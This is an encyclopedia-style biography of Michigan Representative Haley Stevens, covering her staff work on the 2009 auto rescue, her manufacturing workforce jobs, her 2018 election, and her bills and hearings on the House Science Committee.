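# Haley Stevens: from the Obama auto rescue to the House Science Committee

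## Education and the Obama auto rescue

Haley Stevens (born 1983) is an American Democratic politician who has represented Michigan's 11th congressional district, in the Detroit suburbs, since January 2019. Before entering Congress, she worked in industrial policy. In 2009 she was on the staff of the auto rescue, the federal loans and managed bankruptcies that kept General Motors (GM) and Chrysler in business. She later directed workforce training at the Digital Manufacturing and Design Innovation Institute, a public-private research institute in Chicago. In the House she worked largely on the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which writes law for federal civilian research agencies. She ran for the US Senate in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary in August to Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist. On November 1, two days before the general election, she dropped her support for El-Sayed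 and endorsed the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, who lost. Within a day she faced an effort to remove her from the House Democratic Caucus, which includes all House Democrats, according to Solender's *Haley Stevens faces push for removal from House Dem caucus* (2026). Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed expelling her, according to Political Wire's *Nancy Pelosi Opposes Push to Expel Haley Stevens* (2026). As of December 2026, Stevens still holds her House seat, and her term ends in January 2027.

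### American University and the 2008 campaigns

Stevens grew up in Rochester Hills, north of Detroit, and went to American University in Washington, D.C. The fullest account of her years there is a timeline in the university's magazine, *10,000 Hours*. She won a seat in the student government senate as a freshman in 2002 and was elected student government president in 2003. She spent her junior year at Oxford and earned a bachelor's degree in 2005 and a master's in 2007. In 2002 she also volunteered on her first campaign, Mark Shriver's unsuccessful run for Congress.

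Sources disagree about Stevens's degrees and her work for the Michigan Democratic Party in 2006. American University's magazine lists her bachelor's subjects as political science and philosophy, while *Haley Stevens*, a biography from the Catt Center, a women-in-politics center at Iowa State University, lists only political science. The magazine gives her master's as "in philosophy", while the university's profile *The Honorable Haley Stevens* gives it as "in Social Policy & Philosophy". The magazine reports that the party hired her as a field organizer, but the profile describes her as a "volunteer organizer".

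Her next jobs are less contested. In 2007 she joined Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, where she researched economic and Native American policy and compiled the daily briefing. In 2008 she moved to Barack Obama's campaign and worked on his running mate Joe Biden's team. After the election she joined Obama's transition staff and helped with the confirmation of cabinet-level appointees.

### How the auto rescue worked

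By the fall of 2008 the Detroit carmakers were close to missing payments to workers and suppliers. Goolsbee and Krueger (2015), economists who had taken part in the administration's debate, explain the causes in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler*. GM lost almost $40 billion in 2007 and another $31 billion in 2008. Annual US auto sales fell from a peak above 17 million to under 10 million. Detroit's share of those sales had also fallen, from 71 percent in 1998 to 47 percent in 2008, while pension and health costs for retirees stayed fixed.

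In November 2008 the heads of GM, Chrysler and Ford asked Congress for a $25 billion loan, but Congress adjourned without agreeing on one. President George W. Bush's administration then lent GM and Chrysler about $17.4 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress had created that October to deal with the financial crisis. Ford, which had borrowed heavily in 2006, declined the money. The loans required both companies to submit viability plans by February 2009 and meet a set of conditions by March 31.

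The Obama administration therefore had a deadline about ten weeks after it took office. It set up the Presidential Task Force on the Auto Industry (the auto task force). Rattner (2009), in *Why We Had to Bail Out GM and Chrysler*, described the task force as a cabinet-level group that received briefings, a group of sub-cabinet economists, and a staff team in the Treasury building that did the daily work. Steven Rattner, a Wall Street financier with no experience of carmaking, led the staff team. His partner was Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had worked on behalf of steelworkers for 12 years. They reported to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and to Larry Summers, the chief White House economic adviser.

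The administration rejected both companies' plans as unrealistic. Rattner doubted that GM and Chrysler could shed enough debt and enough dealers outside bankruptcy, because each cut meant bargaining with many separate parties. But an ordinary bankruptcy could take years, and few people would buy a car with a warranty from a bankrupt company. So the government guaranteed the warranties, and the team used Section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which lets a newly formed company buy the working assets of a bankrupt one. According to RealClearMarkets' *Steven Rattner and the Rescue of GM* (2010), the best parts of GM went to a taxpayer-funded "New G.M." The old company kept the debts and unwanted factories, to wind down and sell over time.

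The advisers disagreed about whether to rescue Chrysler. Goolsbee and Krueger thought its failure would cause great hardship but would not bring down the industry. About three-quarters of Chrysler's sales were in segments such as pickups, minivans and SUVs, where GM and Ford made two-thirds of the competing sales, so many Chrysler buyers would have bought from GM or Ford instead. But a messy liquidation would have eliminated an estimated 300,000 jobs during a recession.

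Accounts of the vote differ. Rattner recalled a four-to-four split at one point. RealClearMarkets, reviewing his later book, reports a 4–3 vote for letting Chrysler die, after which Rattner and Summers supported saving it. Goolsbee and Krueger recalled a straw vote on whether Chrysler would last five years after a merger with the Italian carmaker Fiat, in which a narrow majority thought it would not. Obama made the final decision and chose to rescue both companies.

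GM filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, after Chrysler, and emerged in July. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Rattner left that month and Bloom took over the auto task force. The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013. Baumann and Thompson (2015), in *Unemployment and Public Budget Impacts of the Auto Bailout*, put the total outlay at roughly $80 billion, of which the government recovered all but $9.3 billion. Stevens gave a more favorable account in 2026, when she told the Automotive Leaders Podcast that the government "was repaid" with interest. GM and Chrysler did make their final loan repayments in 2010 and 2011, but the government had also taken large shareholdings, and taxpayers lost money on the investment as a whole.

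### What Stevens did on the team

Rattner hired Stevens early in 2009. He wrote in his book *Overhaul* that she was already on the transition payroll and that he and Brian Deese, a young aide to Summers, "quickly decided to make her our chief of staff". The conservative Washington Free Beacon quoted the passage in *Dem Candidate in Michigan Touts 'Chief of Staff' Job in Obama Auto Task Force*.

The job was mostly operations and outreach. Bridge Michigan (2026), in a fact-check of her Senate campaign's claims, counted 14 mentions of her in the book's 300-plus pages. Most describe her finding offices and meeting rooms, ordering lunch, researching key players and sharing some knowledge of Michigan with the team. In the best-known story, Rattner asked her what the team would give GM's executives for lunch. She said the Treasury had no budget even for bottled water, so he handed her $100 and sent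 her to a sandwich shop.

Stevens's outreach is harder to trace because it happened largely by phone. Bloom told The Detroit News in 2018 that Stevens handled logistics and relations with auto dealers, unions and other constituents. Her spokesperson told Bridge Michigan that Stevens often stayed late to talk with autoworkers who feared for their jobs, hear suggestions and share news of the team's work. "I was the kid from Michigan on that team," Stevens told a Democratic forum in June 2026.

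Her supporters have put this more strongly. EMILYs List, a group that backs Democratic women, calls her "the only Michigander on the team" in its profile *Haley Stevens*, as did her campaign website. Whether that is accurate depends on who counts as a member of the team. Rattner identified Gene Sperling, one of the officials who joined the working team for the Chrysler debate, as a Michigan native, and recalled him arguing "eloquently and passionately" for standing by the heartland.

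Stevens says she took part in the same debate. In a New Yorker interview that Bridge Michigan summarized, she said she spoke up while Rattner and others were weighing liquidation, arguing that ending Chrysler would be a death knell, not a "rescue". Her account is plausible, because colleagues did ask her for a Michigan view and her uncle and stepfather had worked for Chrysler. But it is her own recollection, published 17 years later during a campaign, and it does not establish that her remark influenced anyone. The magazine described her as a "factotum" whom the economists occasionally asked for a Midwestern perspective.

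### The "chief of staff" title

The title became an issue in July 2018, when Stevens was running for the House. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Treasury documents listed her as a "confidential assistant" and a "special assistant". These were mid-level grades that paid about $52,000 to $68,000. Republican opponents accused her of inflating her résumé. In a Michigan Public interview that October, *Democratic 11th District candidate Stevens lists education and infrastructure as top priorities*, Stevens responded that she "wasn't there to be a peacock" and that she was relying on what her boss had told her and on the work she did.

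The documents establish her grade and pay, but they do not show that she made up the title. A government grade and a working title can differ, and Rattner used the working title in print long before she ran for office. His October 2009 article calls her "our energetic young chief of staff" in the same story about the sandwiches that the Free Beacon quoted as evidence of how little power she had. That article is better support than her own side has offered, since a background file from Haley Stevens's campaign (2026) cites a Detroit Free Press column from 2019, after her election.

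Stevens was neither a member of the auto task force nor an official designee to it, according to Bridge Michigan, and she did not make the decisions about restructuring. Bloom's description of her as "chief, cook and bottle washer" is consistent with this, since she was central to running the office but had no vote on Chrysler. His account deserves particular weight because he was Rattner's deputy and then his successor. Rattner left in July 2009, whereas Stevens recalls still being there when GM returned to the stock market in late 2010. Counting her appearances in Rattner's book may therefore understate her later work.

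The politicians who vouch for her make larger claims about her role, and all of them were supporting her candidacies. Obama told a rally in 2018 that she was "a critical part of my team". Gary Peters, a Michigan senator who endorsed her in 2026, cited his dealings with her during the restructuring and remembered her "fighting each and every day". Jennifer Granholm, Michigan's governor at the time, said that she went to Stevens's office many times, which is first-hand evidence that Stevens was a point of contact for the state. Granholm also said that the auto industry is alive today "in large measure" because of Stevens's work. Nothing in the accounts by Rattner, Goolsbee and Krueger supports so large a claim for a staff member.

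### The 200,000 Michigan jobs

Throughout her political career, Stevens has cited the same figure for the Michigan jobs saved by the auto rescue. In 2018 she told Michigan Public that the rescue was responsible for saving 200,000 jobs in the state. When she entered the Senate race in April 2025, she said "we helped save over 200,000 Michigan jobs", as quoted in Metro Times' *Haley Stevens launches Senate campaign focused on auto jobs, Trump tariffs*.

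Bridge Michigan traced the figure to studies by the Center for Automotive Research, a group in Ann Arbor, which put Michigan's losses at 224,000 jobs in a "worst case". The center's national estimate shows the method most clearly. *The Impact on the U.S. Economy of the Successful Automaker Bankruptcies* (2010) compares two runs of a model of the US economy, one with the quick bankruptcies that took place and one with long, disorderly bankruptcies that ended in liquidation. The country lost about 193,000 jobs in 2009 in the first run and 1.33 million in the second. The difference, 1.14 million, is the estimate of jobs saved that year.

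The worst-case loss is larger than the number of jobs saved, because the orderly bankruptcies also cost jobs. If 224,000 is Michigan's total loss in the worst case, the jobs the state lost even with the rescue must be subtracted to find the number saved. The result might still support a claim of "about 200,000" jobs saved, but "over 200,000" is less certain.

The bigger uncertainty is what would have happened without the loans. In *Bankruptcy of Detroit's Big Three Automobile Companies*, the Heritage Foundation criticized an earlier, 2008 study by the same center for assuming that all three companies would shut for a year. Heritage argued that bankrupt firms usually keep operating at a lower level, and its own estimate, which assumed a 30 percent cut in production, was lower, at 453,000 jobs lost nationally in the first year. The objection is weaker against the 2009 scenario, which covered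 only GM and Chrysler. Goolsbee and Krueger add that private lenders willing to fund a restructuring "simply did not exist" in early 2009, so liquidation was a real prospect. They too distrusted the most extreme forecasts, but were confident that a collapse of both companies would have immediately eliminated at least 500,000 to 1 million jobs nationwide.

A study of Michigan alone reached a much smaller number. Baumann and Thompson modeled the state's monthly unemployment from its past levels and the national trend, then looked for a shift after GM's bankruptcy. They found about 7,700 fewer unemployed people in each month from July 2009 to December 2013. They call this estimate conservative because it uses Michigan before the recession as the benchmark, rather than a Michigan that had lost two carmakers. They could not separate the effect of the auto rescue from that of the federal stimulus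 in the same period. They also counted unemployed people, whereas the Center counted jobs, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. The 200,000 figure is a model's worst case, at the high end of what researchers have found for the state.

All of these estimates concern the auto rescue as a whole, including the loans that Bush made before Stevens arrived. No study has isolated the effect of one staff member, and it is hard to see how one could. "Helped save" is a fair phrase for someone who worked on the team. EMILYs List claims more in its profile, which says she "brought workers, auto companies, and union leadership to the same table". She found rooms for meetings and kept in touch with the unions, but the job of brokering the Chrysler deal fell to Rattner and Bloom, according to The New Republic's *Meet the White House Manufacturing Czar*.

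### The two manufacturing offices

Several biographies also say that Stevens helped set up the White House Office of Manufacturing Policy and the Office of Recovery for Automotive Communities and Workers, which grew out of the administration's work on industry. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Haley Stevens* and the Milken Institute's conference biography, also titled *Haley Stevens*, both say she "played a key role in setting up" the offices. The shared wording suggests a common text, so the second is probably not independent confirmation of the first. The Catt Center says only that she was "involved in setting up" the offices. Neither the Chamber nor the Catt Center gives a job title, a date or a task.

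Stevens could plausibly have moved from the auto task force to manufacturing policy through Bloom. By January 2011 he was both head of the task force and Obama's top adviser on manufacturing, as Cwiek reported in *President's top manufacturing advisor "cautiously optimistic" about US auto recovery*. Someone who ran operations for him could well have helped start a new office. But the year-by-year timeline in American University's magazine goes from the auto task force in 2009 to a job in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2012, and mentions neither office. The evidence supports saying only that Stevens was "involved", and even that rests on short biographical notes.

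## Manufacturing training work and the 2018 House election

Stevens stayed with the auto task force until 2011, according to The Story Exchange's *Haley Stevens, Michigan candidate for Congress*. She then became a policy adviser at the Economic Development Administration, a Commerce Department agency, where she worked on its National Digital Engineering Manufacturing Consortium. Her next two jobs were also in manufacturing.

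### The Louisville fellowship

In 2012 Stevens became director of a program on manufacturing innovation and economic growth in Louisville, Kentucky. American University describes the job as part of a two-year fellowship with the city, sponsored by Bloomberg Philanthropies. Stevens later reported a Kentucky Retirement Systems pension in the Clerk of the House's *Financial Disclosure Report* (2017), which supports the account that she held a public job in the state.

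Stevens's exact assignment is unclear. In 2011 Bloomberg Philanthropies began a three-year, $24 million program that paid the salaries of "Innovation Delivery Teams" in Louisville and four other cities. Each team worked on a few problems its mayor had chosen and tracked progress toward targets. Louisville received $4.8 million, and Louisville Public Media (2011) reported that Mayor Greg Fischer picked Margaret Handmaker, the interim economic development director, to lead its team. Gov1's *Louisville creates “Innovation Delivery” team; targets 5 areas* lists the team's first five projects as recycling, minor ambulance calls, vacant properties, homeless pets and rezoning. None of these involved manufacturing, so Stevens may have joined for a later project or held a separate post.

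Her job description is closer to a plan that Fischer and the mayor of Lexington were developing at the time. The Brookings Institution's *Seizing the Manufacturing Moment* (2013) sets out their proposals for a 22-county region with more than 100,000 manufacturing workers. The mayors wanted to double the number of engineering graduates, open more training centers run with employers, and help small firms adopt new technology. But the plan's executive summary does not mention Stevens, and her biographies mention neither the plan nor any results from her time in Louisville.

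### How DMDII worked

In 2014 Stevens moved to Chicago to join the Digital Manufacturing and Design Innovation Institute (DMDII), which later became MxD. UI LABS, an organization that brings universities and companies together on applied research, had announced the institute that February in partnership with the Defense Department. DMDII worked on digital manufacturing, which uses data to connect the stages of designing and making a product. For example, a factory can fit an old machine with equipment that records its output and performance.

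DMDII was a $320 million partnership that combined federal money with contributions from members including companies, universities and nonprofits. It paid for much of its work through competitions. Staff and advisers chose a topic, the institute published a call for proposals with a spending limit, and teams applied. The winners did the work, subject to government approval.

Stevens's title changed while she was there. In December 2015 she was associate director of workforce development and education outreach, according to Today's Medical Developments, a trade magazine. By November 2016 she was director of workforce development and manufacturing engagement, according to Puckett's *UB to create nation's first comprehensive MOOC for digital manufacturing and design* (2016), a University at Buffalo news release. American University's timeline gives only the later title and dates it to 2014.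 LaFave Grace, in *Bringing digital-manufacturing street cred to Washington*, more accurately describes her as "eventually becoming" director.

UI LABS paid Stevens $128,607 in 2016 and $47,050 in 2017, according to her disclosure. The 2017 amount is about four and a half months' pay at the 2016 rate, which suggests she left around the time she began her campaign in late April.

### The online course

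The best-documented project from her time at DMDII is a set of online courses introducing digital manufacturing. In December 2015 the institute offered up to $500,000 for a team to write them for Coursera, a company that hosts university courses online. This was DMDII's first competitive call for a workforce project. RTI International, a research organization that worked with DMDII on the idea, had surveyed human resources professionals and found that fewer than 10 percent had used such courses for staff development, but more than two-thirds expected to.

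DMDII scheduled a workshop for January 14, 2016, where applicants could ask questions and form teams. Puckett dates a workshop about the course to 2015. That may have been an earlier meeting, or the date may be wrong.

The University at Buffalo won the competition and received $380,000 from the Defense Department through DMDII. The school's business outreach center designed the curriculum with faculty and companies, including the engineering software firm Siemens PLM. The finished series had ten courses, counting a final project, and about 40 hours of instruction. University at Buffalo's *Enrollment opens for UB-led MOOCs on digital manufacturing and design* (2017) announced that the first three would start on January 30, 2017. Anyone could watch the videos for free, but the assignments and a certificate cost $49 a month. The last course opened in August, after Stevens had left.

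Puckett reported in *Amplifying UB's "Industry 4.0" expertise worldwide* (2017) that the series had just over 8,000 enrollments from 80 countries by mid-September 2017. The number of people may have been lower, since one person could take several courses. Puckett did not say how many finished or found work as a result. The two learners in the article were a trade official in Chicago who wanted to understand his clients' business and a young engineer in India looking for his first paid job.

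Stevens made the course part of her campaign. "I created an online, digital manufacturing job training program," she said in the television ad *New Generation* (2018). American University also credits her with having "created" the country's first such program. But Puckett wrote in a 2017 article that Buffalo created it, and named the five faculty members who taught it. In 2016, Stevens herself had treated the teaching material as Buffalo's work, praising the university's "practical and thorough approach" and describing DMDII's part as finding a need and bringing in Coursera.

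Stevens was a senior member of DMDII's workforce staff when it announced the competition, and she spoke for the institute about it. Buffalo would probably not have written this series without DMDII's call and money. It would be accurate to say that Stevens helped commission the series, but not that she created it, because the university did that work.

The claim to be first has some outside support, since Buffalo also advertised the series as the nation's first "comprehensive" one on the subject. Stevens's Senate campaign more cautiously called it "one of the first" but still said that she created it.

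The same television ad said Stevens had "prioritized technical skills training for younger students". This probably refers to a program that taught digital manufacturing to middle and high school students, which The Story Exchange says she launched in Chicago. The Story Exchange gives no enrollment figures or results.

### The study of 165 job roles

DMDII's other large workforce project of the period was *The Digital Workforce Succession in Manufacturing*, a study with the staffing company ManpowerGroup to define the jobs that factories would need as they adopted digital technology. ManpowerGroup led the work, with more than 50 reviewers and specialists from over 30 organizations, according to MxD's *Jobs Taxonomy*. ManpowerGroup's *The Future Factory* lists Siemens, Microsoft, Caterpillar and General Electric among the partners.

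The study identified 165 roles, such as "collaborative robotics technician", and described the work and education each would require. It profiled 20 of them in depth, according to Manufacturing USA's *UI Labs and ManpowerGroup Identify 165 Digital Roles in Next-Generation Manufacturing Jobs*. Kowalski (2019), in *Prepared Statement of Rebekah Kowalski*, explained on ManpowerGroup's behalf that the roles were either new or changed versions of existing ones, so MxD overstates the finding when it calls all 165 "new". She said the research pointed to more work for analysts, specialists, testers and technicians, while routine jobs such as packing were at risk.

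MxD reports that universities used the study to plan courses and that Dow Chemical consulted it when staffing a new digital operations center. These examples do not show whether the study's predictions were right or whether workers got better jobs.

Stevens's part in the study is uncertain. MxD gives August 2017 as the completion date, several months after she apparently left. SSTI, an organization that follows technology-based economic development, called the study a "year-long body of work", so it probably began while she was running workforce development at DMDII. She could well have helped plan it. But none of these accounts credits her, including Kowalski's statement to a House subcommittee that she chaired by then.

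### The 2018 Democratic primary

Stevens announced her campaign against Dave Trott, a second-term Republican, on April 27, 2017. She had tested the idea with an online fundraising page after a microphone picked up one of Trott's aides calling protesters at a town hall "un-American". The page drew almost $25,000 in pledges in about three weeks, according to The Story Exchange.

Trott's spokesman, Stu Sandler, called Stevens a "carpetbagger", someone who moves to a place to seek office there, and linked her to Hillary Clinton's "failed campaign". Roll Call's *Auto Bailout Chief of Staff to Run Against Trott* (2017) reported her spokesperson's reply that she had worked only on Clinton's 2008 campaign, not the 2016 one. Stevens said that Michigan was her home, although she had worked in Washington and Chicago. She had grown up in the district but had moved back only that year, which gave Sandler's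 criticism some basis.

In September Trott announced he would retire. The Cook Political Report changed its rating of the seat from "Likely Republican" to "Toss Up". Republican legislators had drawn the district in 2011 to include Detroit's most Republican inner suburbs and leave out the heavily Democratic city of Pontiac. Donald Trump won it 49 to 45 percent in 2016. But the district had more college graduates than any other in Michigan, and it was the only one in the state where Trump did not improve on Mitt Romney's 2012 margin.

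Five Democrats reached the primary ballot. Tim Greimel, a former Democratic leader in the state House, had the most endorsements, including those of many labor unions. Suneel Gupta, a technology entrepreneur, had raised the most money. Progressive groups supported Fayrouz Saad, who had worked for Detroit's mayor and the Obama administration. Nancy Skinner reported no fundraising. Stevens ran on the auto rescue and her manufacturing work, and the Michigan Teamsters union backed her. The four leading candidates all said they would oppose Nancy Pelosi as House Democratic leader.

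A poll for the Detroit Free Press on July 23 and 24 put Greimel ahead, with 34 percent of voters undecided. The table compares the poll with the August 7 result, using figures from Ballotpedia's *Michigan's 11th Congressional District election (August 7, 2018 Democratic primary)*.

| Candidate | Raised by mid-July | July poll | Votes | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haley Stevens | Over $1 million | 17% | 24,309 | 27.0% |
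| Tim Greimel | Over $880,000 | 21% | 19,673 | 21.8% |
| Suneel Gupta | Nearly $1.4 million | 14% | 19,250 | 21.4% |
| Fayrouz Saad | Over $650,000 | 10% | 17,499 | 19.4% |
| Nancy Skinner | None reported | 4% | 9,407 | 10.4% |

Clinton endorsed Stevens on August 5, two days before the vote, and recorded a robocall for her. Politico credited the call with boosting her campaign. It may have helped, but the Free Press had also endorsed Stevens after the poll, on July 27, and an outside group, Reinvesting In America, spent about $75,000 supporting her in the following days. Greimel's lead in the poll was also small compared with the margin of error, which was 3.7 points for each candidate.

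Another reason for caution is that Saad, without Clinton's help, finished 9.4 points above her share in the poll, almost as large a gain as Stevens's 10 points. Most undecided voters seem to have chosen someone other than Greimel, and Stevens started from a stronger position than the others. She won with just over a quarter of the vote, 4,636 votes ahead of Greimel.

### The general election

Stevens's Republican opponent was Lena Epstein, who co-owned her family's automotive oil business and had co-chaired Trump's 2016 campaign in Michigan. Both candidates emphasized their ties to the car industry, but Stevens attributed its recovery to the auto rescue, while Epstein credited business leaders.

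Stevens promised to protect the Affordable Care Act, add a public insurance plan and let people aged 55 to 65 buy into Medicare. She also supported tuition-free community college and more money for Pell grants, the federal aid for low-income students. Ballotpedia's *Michigan's 11th Congressional District election, 2018* summarizes her position as support for a $15 federal minimum wage. She was less definite on her website, where she supported an increase and "encouraging larger businesses to support" $15.

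Republicans questioned her auto task force title during the race. Stevens raised $4.2 million in the 2018 cycle, compared with Epstein's $2.7 million. Outside spending also favored Stevens. Ballotpedia's list, which relies on news reports and may be incomplete, includes about $4.7 million from groups supporting her or opposing Epstein. The largest share, about $2.6 million, came from a group belonging to Michael Bloomberg, whose foundation had sponsored her Louisville fellowship. On the other side, a pro-Trump group announced plans to spend $850,000.

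In October, a poll by The New York Times and Siena College found Stevens ahead by 45 to 38 percent, but a Target Insyght poll later that month had the candidates tied at 48. On November 6, Stevens won by 51.8 to 45.2 percent, or 181,912 votes to 158,463. Two minor candidates shared the rest.

Obama endorsed Stevens before the general election and praised her at a Detroit rally in October. His support reinforced her main message. However, he endorsed dozens of Democrats that fall and used the rally to urge a vote for the whole party, according to Michigan Public's *Fact check* (2026). No poll measured how many votes his support or Clinton's brought her.

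Stevens gave much of the credit to people who had never been active in politics. In an interview with Solis Doyle and Crallé for the consulting firm Brunswick, she recalled asking supporters to invite her home to meet relatives who had voted differently, and introducing herself to men in Trump hats. The Free Press likewise said her early start had energized Democrats and independents who were worried about the country's direction.

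The national mood was probably at least as important. In the Times poll, 52 percent of the district's voters disapproved of Trump and 42 percent approved, and half wanted Democrats to control the House. Democrats gained 40 House seats nationwide that year. Stevens's win and Elissa Slotkin's in the neighboring 8th district left Michigan's House delegation with seven members from each party.

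## Work on the House Science Committee

Stevens joined the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) in January 2019, just after Democrats took the House majority. They made her chair of its Research and Technology Subcommittee in her first term, and she has done most of her work on science and artificial intelligence (AI) there.

The committee oversees agencies including the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for research, much of it at universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that studies measurement and publishes voluntary technical standards for companies. It also oversees the Energy Department's national laboratories. The committee can create programs, give these agencies duties and authorize spending, but the money has to come from a separate appropriations bill, which another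 committee writes.

### Posts and powers

Stevens chaired the subcommittee in the 116th Congress (2019–2021) and the 117th (2021–2023), according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019) and *117th Roster* (2021). When Republicans won the House, she became ranking member, the minority party's senior member. She has held that post since, opposite Mike Collins of Georgia in the 118th Congress (2023–2025) and Jay Obernolte of California in the 119th (2025–2027). The committee's *119th Official Roster* also lists her on the Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee. Outside the committee, she has served on the House education committee and on a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

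A subcommittee's chair decides what it examines and when, and the majority chooses most of the witnesses. In 2019 Stevens held hearings on the NSF budget, scientific integrity in federal agencies and sustainable chemistry, according to Vote Smart, which collects politicians' statements. A ranking member gives the second opening statement and asks questions, but cannot schedule a hearing or bring a bill to a vote.

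The full committee's June 2026 session on ten AI bills shows how little the Democratic minority can do without Republican votes. Democrats won several amendments by voice vote. But they lost recorded votes on writing an NSF program called ExpandAI into law and on creating up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' *Full Committee Markup*. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's top Democrat, complained in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* that Republicans had blocked consideration of other Democratic proposals.

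### Bills she led and bills she joined

Stevens led the House versions of two measures that became law and cosponsored a third. Two of her later bills did not become law during the Congress in which she first introduced them.

| House bill | Her role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building Blocks of STEM Act (H.R. 1665) | Sponsor | Law in December 2019, through a Senate bill |
| IOGAN Act (H.R. 4355) | Cosponsor | Law in December 2020, through a Senate bill |
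| NIST for the Future Act (H.R. 4609) | Lead sponsor | Folded into the CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 |
| EPIC Act (H.R. 8673) | Sponsor | Not enacted in 2024; reintroduced in April 2025 |
| Small Business AI Advancement Act (H.R. 9197) | Co-lead with Collins | Approved by the committee in 2024; not enacted that Congress |

The Building Blocks of STEM Act was the first bill Stevens introduced and the first she got through the House, according to her office's *House Passes Rep. Stevens' Building Blocks of STEM Act* (2019). It concerned science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) education for young children. She introduced it on March 11, 2019, with Jim Baird of Indiana, the subcommittee's senior Republican, and the House passed it on July 23. As often happens with companion bills, Congress then enacted the Senate version, S. 737, sponsored by Jacky Rosen of Nevada.

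U.S. Congress' *Building Blocks of STEM Act* (2019) is a modest law. It requires only that NSF consider children's ages when awarding grants in a program for school-level research, so that more work covers preschool and elementary pupils. Grants may also support research on why girls take up or avoid science, including the influence of teachers, parents, mentors and even seating arrangements, and may pay for teacher training and computing programs for girls. The law provides no new money. Stevens's office had described the House bill in stronger terms, as one that "instructs" NSF to allocate research funding more equitably.

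The IOGAN Act, short for Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks, was about deepfakes. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network generates artificial images or sound, another is trained to detect the fakes, and training them against each other improves both. Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the House bill, and LegiScan's *US HB4355* (2019) lists Stevens first among nine cosponsors. The House passed it by voice vote in December 2019, but it stalled in a Senate committee. A related Senate bill from Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Jerry Moran of Kansas became law a year later.

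The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) requires NSF to fund research on manipulated content. This research may include forensic tools, watermarks and ways to teach the public to recognize fakes. NIST must support research on measurements and standards for the technology and consider whether voluntary standards are feasible. The law gave both agencies a year to report to Congress on working with companies to detect fakes. It also covers other techniques, because Congress expected them to emerge, but it puts no duty on the companies that make or host deepfakes. In June 2026, the committee approved a bill directing NIST to support standards for detecting AI-generated content and disclosing its origin.

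Stevens's most important bill was the NIST for the Future Act, which she introduced in July 2021 with Mike Waltz of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Republican, and the full committee's leaders from both parties. It renewed NIST's legal authority for five years and authorized $7.07 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future Act of 2021* (2021). In *Science Committee Members Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Reauthorize NIST*, she argued that Congress "must not overlook this essential agency" as it assembled a larger package on competition with China.

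The House passed the bill on February 4, 2022, as part of that package, the America COMPETES Act. Athey's *Wednesday Q+A with Haley Stevens* (2022) credited Stevens with "a major role in putting together several parts" of the House package. She was later one of 81 House members named to negotiate a joint text with the Senate. The result became law in August as the CHIPS and Science Act.

That law, U.S. Congress' *HR 4346* (2022), puts the incentives for semiconductor factories in Division A and the research programs in Division B. The NIST provisions are in Division B, under a title that kept the name "National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future". Stevens tends to claim credit for the whole law. In February 2026 she told a hearing that she had helped pass it "to get U.S.-made cars back on the lot" after supply chain disruptions. She did help pass it, but her clearest contribution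 was to the NIST title, not to the factory subsidies that her remark brings to mind.

The NIST title's section on AI calls on the agency to support standards for "safe and trustworthy" systems, publish cybersecurity tools and create a framework for managing AI risks, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *42 USC 18937* (2022). NIST had already begun drafting the framework under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Stevens's subcommittee held a hearing on managing AI risks in September 2022, and NIST released the framework, which is voluntary for companies, in 2023.

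Stevens has also said that "we led the development" of the 2020 act, which coordinates federal AI research. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chairs the full committee, also credits the committee with leading that work. His account supports her claim about the committee but doesn't show what she personally contributed.

In the minority, she has kept working on NIST with Republicans. The EPIC Act, which she sponsored with Obernolte in 2024, would create a nonprofit foundation to support the agency. FedScoop reported that the foundation would supplement NIST's funding and help bring its inventions to market. The Small Business AI Advancement Act, which she led with Collins, was one of nine AI bills the committee approved in 2024. The Republican chairman opened that session by saying the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine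 AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

### The 2019 hearing on AI and work

On September 24, 2019, Stevens chaired a hearing on AI's effect on jobs. She opened with a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities. She expected jobs to "transform, rather than disappear", and said companies in her district were struggling to fill vacancies. She also said that 65 percent of children starting elementary school would end up in kinds of jobs that did not yet exist, but gave no source for this figure.

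The witnesses largely shared her view. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said AI would fully automate few if any occupations but would affect almost all of them. A radiologist's job, for instance, had 27 tasks. Machine learning was getting good at reading scans but was of little use in counseling patients. Brynjolfsson worried less about mass unemployment than about slow productivity growth and inequality. He was speaking three years before ChatGPT, and machines can now do some of the things his assessment assumed they could not.

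Rebekah Kowalski of ManpowerGroup presented a study of 165 manufacturing roles that the company had conducted with DMDII. She also cited a survey in which 87 percent of employers expected to keep or increase their headcount over the next two years as they adopted digital technology, while 9 percent expected cuts.

Stevens asked Arthur Lupia, an NSF official, what researchers still needed to learn about people working alongside robots. Lupia talked about trust, saying that a worker has to rely on the machine but must also be able to override it, and that doing so too early or too late can cause harm. She asked Kowalski how employers could write job descriptions when skills were changing so fast. Kowalski recommended hiring people for their potential, as companies had done in the 1950s and 1960s, and training them continuously.

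In a second round, Stevens turned to ethics. Brynjolfsson warned that systems trained on past human decisions about hiring, loans or parole can repeat or amplify the biases in them. It is also hard to see why a neural network reached a given answer. One remedy is to feed the system many cases that differ in chosen characteristics and compare the results. This can reveal a bias, which developers can then correct. Asked which of the 165 roles might help, Kowalski named the "digital era enterprise ethicist", who would decide how far a company should go.

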